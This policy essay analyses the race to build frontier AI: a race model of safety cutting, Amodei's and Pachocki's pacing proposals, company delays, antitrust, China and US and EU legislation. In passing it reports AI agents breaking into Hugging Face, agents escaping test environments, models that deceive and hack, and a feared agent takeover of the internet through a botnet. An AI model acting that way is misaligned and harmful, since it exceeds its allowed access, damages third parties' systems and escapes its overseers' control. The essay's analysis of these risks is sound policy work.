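In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

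Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds losing to another team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by going below *s* − *d*. It has two options:

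- It can stay behind. The leader then succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team.
- It can overtake. Its own AI then succeeds with a probability just under *s* − *d*, which is also what overtaking is worth to it.

The second team has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team, however many teams are behind it. For a lead of 0.2, it works out like this:

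| Enmity | Highest safety level the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 / 1 = 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 | 0% |

If enmity is 0.5 and the leader starts with a safety level of 0.7, staying behind is worth 0.35 to the second team. But the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.5, so it overtakes. The leader then cuts its precautions slightly to get back in front, the second team cuts again, and so on until the leader is at 0.4 and the second team is at 0.2, when the second team gains nothing by cutting further. The leader still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

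Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all possible leads. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, their formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. If the two teams knew nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, the risk would fall to 50%. Knowledge increases the danger here because teams that can see the race is close take more risks.

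The model is too simple for these percentages to be forecasts. It has one race and one winner, whereas AI companies release new models every few weeks and customers can switch between them. It also assumes that all teams have the same enmity, that they know exactly how much risk they are taking, and that every team would lose everything in a disaster. A company that expected to escape some of the damage would have even less reason to be careful. But the model does show that a leader has less room for caution when its lead is small or a rival hates to lose. Armstrong and colleagues also mention a way out, which is for the teams to agree to keep their precautions. The leader would then no longer have to fear that a rival would overtake it by cutting precautions.

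In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that precautions can help a company as well as slow it down. Responsible practices can attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. This probably works well for precautions that are cheap and easy to see, such as publishing a safety report. It is less likely to work for a delay of several months, because a rival that copied the delay would lose sales, and one that didn't could win customers. Amodei also admits that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

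### Why Amodei wants more time now

In 2023, Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither Anthropic's Dario Amodei nor OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and hack, so researchers can study the behavior they want to prevent. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical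 levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

There is good evidence that testers could use more time, since Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra and the UK's AI Security Institute did not finish its tests. But researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so a company could always say that the best time to slow down is later. Amodei gives two reasons to start now. AI began to speed up its own development noticeably this summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar goals and greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He bases this on his judgment of a trend and does not offer a calculation.

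Delay would also harm people. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Rodriguez (2026) answers in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that people could keep using today's models during a slowdown, and that those models alone could transform medicine and science. That reduces the harm from waiting, but not for a patient whose treatment depended on a better model.

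### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
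3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this supports the argument but not any particular policy.

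The November essay outlines a possible law with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of the models they sell. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models and audit companies. The law would require embedded evaluators. It would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Finally, it would control the pace of frontier development as a whole by blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

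The most original part of the proposal is a speed limit, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). With a 60-day wait, about six generations of models a year could each help build the next, and with a 90-day wait about four, even if the AI could do all the work in an afternoon. The limit would therefore matter more as AI research got faster. But it would not limit how much each generation improves on the last, and people and older models could keep working during the wait.

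Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. thezvi objects that he asserts the last claim without explaining it, and asks whether he would support a pause that included every country. His answer would show whether he opposes a pause itself or only one that rivals could ignore.

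### Pachocki's capability thresholds

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favors limiting how capable models become until safety research catches up. In *An Alien Mind*, published six days before Amodei's first essay, Pachocki (2026) writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety requirements, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

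On November 22 he suggested how to measure the limits. Before a model learns to follow instructions, it learns to predict the next token in a text, and perplexity measures how badly it does so. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the models that began solving those problems, so a modest gain in prediction accompanied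 a very large gain in ability.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One example, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), is a new way to detect unwanted behavior without having to read a model's reasoning. He expects new capabilities to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know which ones and does not propose that range as the limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he has not specified the first limit or when it would take effect.

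Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself lists several problems with perplexity: companies use different data, a score does not correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. The most serious problem is that perplexity ignores what a model learns after its initial training. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and in between had taught its models to reason. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed one of the largest advances in the history of AI. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

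Differences in data are easier to deal with. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, using the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), and the model scored 0.819. So two companies can produce comparable scores if they want to.

Publishing perplexity scores could be risky, according to the race model, because it tells each company how close the others are. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI answers that it already makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. But the information it lacks there is about other labs' precautions, not their capabilities. Companies that can see only one another's capabilities may race harder, but they could keep to an agreement if they could also check one another's precautions. Perplexity scores reveal only capabilities, so they would do the most good together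 with some way of checking precautions.

A threshold could also last much longer than a waiting period, because nobody knows how long it will take to find a new way to monitor AI. If the research took three years, companies would have strong reasons to argue after one year that they had already met the requirement. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would soften the consequence of crossing a threshold by giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing is worth its downsides, but they think governments should prepare for it.

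### What the companies have held back

Companies have already delayed several things, and the effect depends on what they delay. If a company postpones only the release of a finished model, its staff can still use that model to build the next one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore does not count longer testing before release as pacing.

| Company | What it held back | How long | Directly slows the growth of capabilities? |
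|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | No |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it planned to deploy | Two weeks in the summer | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until at least mid-September | Yes |
| OpenAI | Release of a successor to Astra | Dropped in September | No |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Yes |
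| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days | Yes, a little |

OpenAI announced its summer pause on August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused partly because of the Hugging Face break-in and partly because early results suggested that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. During the pause, staff secured the company's research environments and expanded its monitoring while smaller training runs continued, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after the announcement.

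OpenAI has shown restraint since then. It abandoned the release of a successor to Astra in September after the model did worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame. OpenAI also says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but it does not say how large.

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and improve its alignment. It says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier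 models. Its 14-day rule is a trial of Amodei's proposed speed limit, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants Congress to require.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would have given up half its lead. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

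Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because he is describing the cost to Anthropic and they the effect on the world. When one company postpones one training run, its staff can use the time for other research and its rivals continue as before. The forecasters' estimate comes from a model, and forecasters with other views might get a different number. Mother Jones quotes the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, the world would gain less than a month, far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

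Rivals did continue as before. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta was speeding up in the same week that OpenAI announced its pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its stock market listing, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi.

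Like the restriction of Mythos, these delays are evidence against the view that competition leaves companies no choice, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work they could have continued. But most of the delays that affected training lasted only weeks, about as long as you would expect if a company could use part of a short lead for safety and then had to resume.

According to Rodriguez, a 2025 update to OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. The second team in the race model behaves the same way. The clause could deter a rival that cares about keeping safeguards in general use, because the rival has less to gain from cutting its own if it expects OpenAI to do the same. It probably wouldn't deter a reckless rival. In June, Anthropic made its own conditional pledge, to slow down if every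 rival did. The November delay is a stronger commitment because it applies whatever the others do.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They did not ask for a slowdown yet. Companies could respond to this pressure by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement might be illegal.

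US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors because they can leave customers with less choice or higher prices. A company is allowed to postpone its own model, but if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to postpone theirs, it could look like an agreement between two manufacturers to make less, even if their reason was safety. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

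On September 18, six days after that essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

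The subscribers may find it hard to prove an agreement, because executives can say similar things in public without promising one another anything. Judging by their releases that autumn, the companies don't appear to have agreed to hold back. Still, the suit gives lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing release schedules with one another, which they would need to do to coordinate a delay.

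The legal risk probably depends on what companies agree to. Sharing a method for testing models doesn't restrict anyone's products, but agreeing on a common release date does. Pachocki's thresholds fall in between, because they are safety standards that could also keep better models off the market. If a law imposed the limit, companies would not need to agree among themselves. But Amodei, quoted by The Indian Express in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, wants them to set voluntary standards in the meantime because passing laws takes time. Companies that try to coordinate before Congress acts risk being sued.

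### China and the size of the lead

"We can't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He argued that China would not pause, and that if it pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. In the race model, his view fits a team with an enmity close to 1. But how cautious the leader can be depends on how much the team behind it minds losing, so if the United States is ahead, China's attitude matters more than Bessent's.

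Bessent may well be right that China would not slow down, but that doesn't mean it would take the lead. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. They do this by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that have already worked, and sometimes stealing secrets.

If American companies tested each model for six more months before releasing it, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between them might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead, but perhaps by less than one would expect. Each step up in ability requires some multiple of the computing power needed for the previous one. If that multiple were ten, a company that gave up half its computing power would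 fall back by only about a third of a step.

These are estimates of a situation that has never occurred, and the argument is weaker for stolen secrets, which can reach China before any release. Still, the argument suggests that the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement with China. It could not do so indefinitely, because in the race model, a country that uses part of its lead to be cautious has less room for caution afterward.

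Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI, for instance by securing critical computer systems before attackers reach them. A long slowdown by careful companies could leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers who use other developers' models. Pachocki still thinks racing forward at all costs would be absurd. Much of the defensive work could continue during a slowdown if existing models stayed in use, unless a careless rival got far enough ahead.

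### Investors

Altman said in September that it would be ill-advised to list OpenAI on the stock market with so much happening in AI safety. ABC Color's *Altman afirma que "sería poco aconsejable" sacar OpenAI a bolsa* (2026) reports that he was prepared to act against his investors' immediate financial interests to keep AI under human control. Anthropic listed its shares two months later. In its prospectus, it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

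So far, investors have not punished Anthropic for slowing down. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the announcement. Investors may also have thought that a six-week delay would cost the company very little. They might react differently to a six-month delay in which OpenAI took Anthropic's customers.

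A stock market listing can also make it harder for a company to share information. Anthropic has not published perplexity scores like OpenAI's. thezvi suggests securities law may be one reason, because Anthropic is in a restricted period until December 14 and a new figure could lead to claims that the prospectus should have included it. But Microsoft, also a public company, published its score.

### A delay nobody else can see

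No outsider saw Anthropic's original training schedule, and none will see when training starts. Tech Trenches therefore argues that people have only the company's word for the delay. The author believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because its October prospectus already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus is decent evidence that the delay is real, but it doesn't show how long Anthropic would have taken anyway or what it must achieve before training starts.

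The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts work on safety and Anthropic decides what counts. Even an honest company would find that hard to decide. Pachocki notes that progress in alignment has usually come with progress in AI generally. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, helped align early AI assistants and also made them much more useful. A researcher could spend the 14 days using a new model to work on a similar method and truthfully call it safety work.

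Embedded evaluators could check which projects used the model during those two weeks. Anthropic could give them its planned training dates in advance, so they could confirm a delay without revealing the schedule to competitors. But thezvi says companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised. A common limit would be harder to check, because companies would have to trust evidence about their rivals' computers. For this reason, Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up development of verification technology.

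### The charge of self-interest

Amodei's pacing plan has revived the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that keep competitors out. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, shares this suspicion and adds that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not the officials who could shut it down. It is fair to say that Amodei's plan needs protections against abuse by regulators.

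The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and licensed testers cost a small company proportionately more, but a 60-to-90-day wait would apply mainly to companies already at the frontier. Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause, and wants states to still be able to pass stricter laws. A company that only wanted protection would more likely ask for a single, weak federal law.

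Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says tech companies often announce one position and then pay lobbyists to promote the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Pachocki's essay names third-party auditors as one way to enforce safety requirements, but it does not commit OpenAI to any particular bill. Companies' private statements to legislators are probably better evidence of what they want than their essays are.

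Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that September and accused both companies of racing to build self-improving AI. He also wrote that many senior people express more fear in private than in public. This suggests that the executives may believe their own warnings and keep racing because they expect the others to, though the racing could also mean that the warnings are insincere.

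### What would show that restraint is possible

Anthropic will have to decide in January whether to start training its next model. Before then, it could list the security and alignment results it needs before starting, give the list to METR, and let METR announce whether it has met them. If Anthropic missed a target and waited while a rival released a better model, that would be good evidence that a company can hold back even when doing so is expensive. If it started anyway, people would have reason to think it put its schedule ahead of the results.

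OpenAI could commit to a number for Pachocki's first limit without waiting for the rest of the industry, and say what it would do if a rival crossed the limit first. The strongest evidence for collective restraint would be two or more companies reaching a common limit, stopping, and letting outsiders verify that none of them was secretly training a better model. The pause would also have to last longer than any of them could comfortably sustain. No frontier companies have done this yet.

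## Whether governments and voters can set the terms

Legislators could set a common limit on AI development without agreement among companies, but they would have to act in time, which they have found hard with each new technology.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. For example, a city council in 1910 could easily have kept cars out of the center, but had little reason to. Fifty years later it had plenty of reasons, but by then the suburbs were full of people who could not get to work without a car. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and advised people to prefer decisions that are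 easy to correct, since many will turn out to be wrong.

With AI, regulators face both halves of the dilemma at once. When a new model arrives, they know little about its effects, and firms and schools already rely on AI from using earlier models. But a single model is much easier to withdraw than a road network, because customers can usually go back to an older model.

### Laws that come late and laws already in force

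The claim that law falls behind technology has its own name, the pacing problem. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, argue that by the time anyone formally identifies a fault in an AI system, developers have already moved on by several generations. The US Congress's response to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits this description:

- **June 4, 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, publish a 269-page draft AI law.
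- **July:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- **July 23:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. Two other members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.
- **July 29:** A Senate committee postpones its work on AI bills until September.
- **September 3:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
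- **September 17:** Eleven other AI bills have cleared a House committee, but none has reached the floor.
- **November 17:** OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra.
- **December 4:** Congress has three major proposals on frontier AI before it and has passed none of them.

Congressional procedure causes part of the delay. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the original draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its writers split it up. According to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, this Congress had passed only one AI law by the summer, against sharing deepfakes and "revenge porn".

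One reply to the pacing problem is that general duties apply from the first day and don't go out of date when a new model arrives. Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care whatever they make, so Hugging Face could sue without waiting for a law about AI agents.

General legal duties work well for ordinary accidents but poorly for catastrophes. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, which Amin and colleagues overlook when they count lawsuits among the remedies that come too late because the harm has already happened. But the incentive is weak when victims cannot trace the harm to a product, or when the harm would cost more than the company is worth. Older laws can also fit badly. Laws against hacking generally depend on whether someone meant to get in without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. A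 liability suit also does not give an official the power to halt a dangerous training run.

### The EU AI Act beside the models of the same years

The European Union has the most comprehensive AI law in force. Its dates look like this next to the models of the time:

| Date | The AI Act | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | GPT-3, released in 2020 |
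| March to May 2024 | Parliament and member states adopt it | Claude 3 and GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | GPT-5, released five days later |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-6 Astra, released a month later |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Not yet known |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Not yet known |

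The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. That made sense for a tool that screens job applications, but not for a model that can be used for many purposes. ChatGPT came out while lawmakers were still negotiating the law, and they added duties for providers of general-purpose models. So legislators can respond to a new technology, at least while they are still writing the law.

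The first set of high-risk duties was due to begin in August 2026 and the second in August 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the first by 16 months and the second by a year. Lawmakers chose this delay, so procedure only partly explains the law's slowness.

The EU's most important powers over frontier models are already in force. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to conduct its own evaluation of a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

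The Commission has been slow to use these powers. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after agents from both companies had got out of test environments. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU can regulate what companies sell to Europeans but not some of the most dangerous things the companies do before selling it.

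### What the US government has stopped without a new law

The United States has no comparable statute, but its government has taken a frontier model off the market, which the EU has not done. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the company received an order under export control law to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It disabled Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all customers that day. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

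In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says the government's letter did not give details of the danger. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and it replied that the method revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government restored access after 19 days and never explained the order. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the order was justified only from Anthropic's account.

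The episode is strong evidence that a released model can be recalled. But officials used a law about foreigners, and everyone lost access only because Anthropic did not try to separate its users by nationality. If the company had been able to do that overnight, Americans could have kept using the models.

The government also has an informal way to delay a release. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before anyone else gets them. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Later that month, however, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. For two weeks it limited the model to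 a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with officials. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes Sam Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was fine, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

Companies had good reason to comply with a voluntary request so soon after the order against Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, so the public could not know which models it covered.

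In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. A proper process would include published thresholds, time limits and someone to answer for the decisions. Without these, she argues, the outcome depends on relationships and too often on politics. Anthropic was suing the administration over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it when the export order arrived. The two may be unrelated, but nobody outside the government can check.

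The US government has power over frontier companies. Voters have much less, because they can hardly judge how officials apply a standard that those officials keep secret.

### What the bills in Congress would let government stop

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI safety laws. California's, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The states can fine companies that break these laws, but none of the laws sets up a system for approving models before release.

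The main federal bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes the ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed.

| Proposal | What government could stop | Main weakness |
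|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Models it finds dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The release of any advanced model it has not approved | Depends on outside organizations for testing |
| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | The release of dangerous models, and growth in capabilities above a set rate | Most measures would begin only after 18 months |
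| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced development until Congress regulates it | Hard to say which systems count |

How a law defines danger helps determine when the government can intervene. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The commerce secretary could have suspended a company's AI development only if that risk was imminent, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in was a clear warning, but it probably would not have met that test. ARI, an advocacy group, complained that in practice the July version left developers to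 decide whether to release a dangerous model.

The SAFE AI Act is the broadest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff could use them, and again before release. Developers would be liable when their models did unintended harm to third parties, which would settle much of the legal uncertainty about a case like Hugging Face's. The government's AI standards center could also prevent fully automated AI research by requiring a minimum level of human oversight. Neither of the other bills deals directly with the speed of development. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

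Its worst problem is the delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the law would take effect 18 months after passage. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can manage would double five times in that period, growing by a factor of 32. If the trend held, the limit would rise from 27 hours to about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work, before any company had to meet the standards. Even if the trend slows, as it may well do, Congress would be writing standards for systems very different from the ones it held hearings about.

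Sanders and Casar would avoid the timing problem by stopping advanced development first and regulating afterward. But their summary, as WLRN quotes it, defines superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Today's models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet they can't do some work that a competent graduate student could. A company could therefore argue for years that its model still falls short of humans at something. The second part of the definition, systems able to dominate humans or overthrow the government, is closer to what people fear, but nobody could safely test for it.

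### A voluntary accord

While Congress debated, the president chose self-regulation. On September 29 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for all AI, so it has nothing to do with the systems Sanders and Casar want to ban.) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

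1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed

The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also names no government auditor and no common testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The following week, Schiff argued that profit and global competition make voluntary safeguards insufficient (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*), and the race model supports his doubt.

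The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees "will aim" to meet by the end of January. The public will soon be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors, but it will be harder to tell whether an auditor found anything, because under the published terms the reports go to the board.

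### The hotline with China

A national law cannot bind developers abroad, which is the usual argument against passing one. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments confirming the agreement in nearly identical words. The two governments planned their next exchange for November.

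A quick call over a channel like this could prevent retaliation if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, which officials in Beijing might take for an attack. But neither country has promised to limit what it builds. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. Earlier that week, other world leaders had proposed international control of AI without either country's support.

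The nuclear precedent is mildly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and that August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They took nine more years to limit the number of their missiles. Both governments could detect a large nuclear explosion from far away, whereas a training run happens inside a building that looks like any other data center. A treaty to limit AI training would need inspectors or a technical means of verification that does not yet exist at scale.

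### What voters say they want

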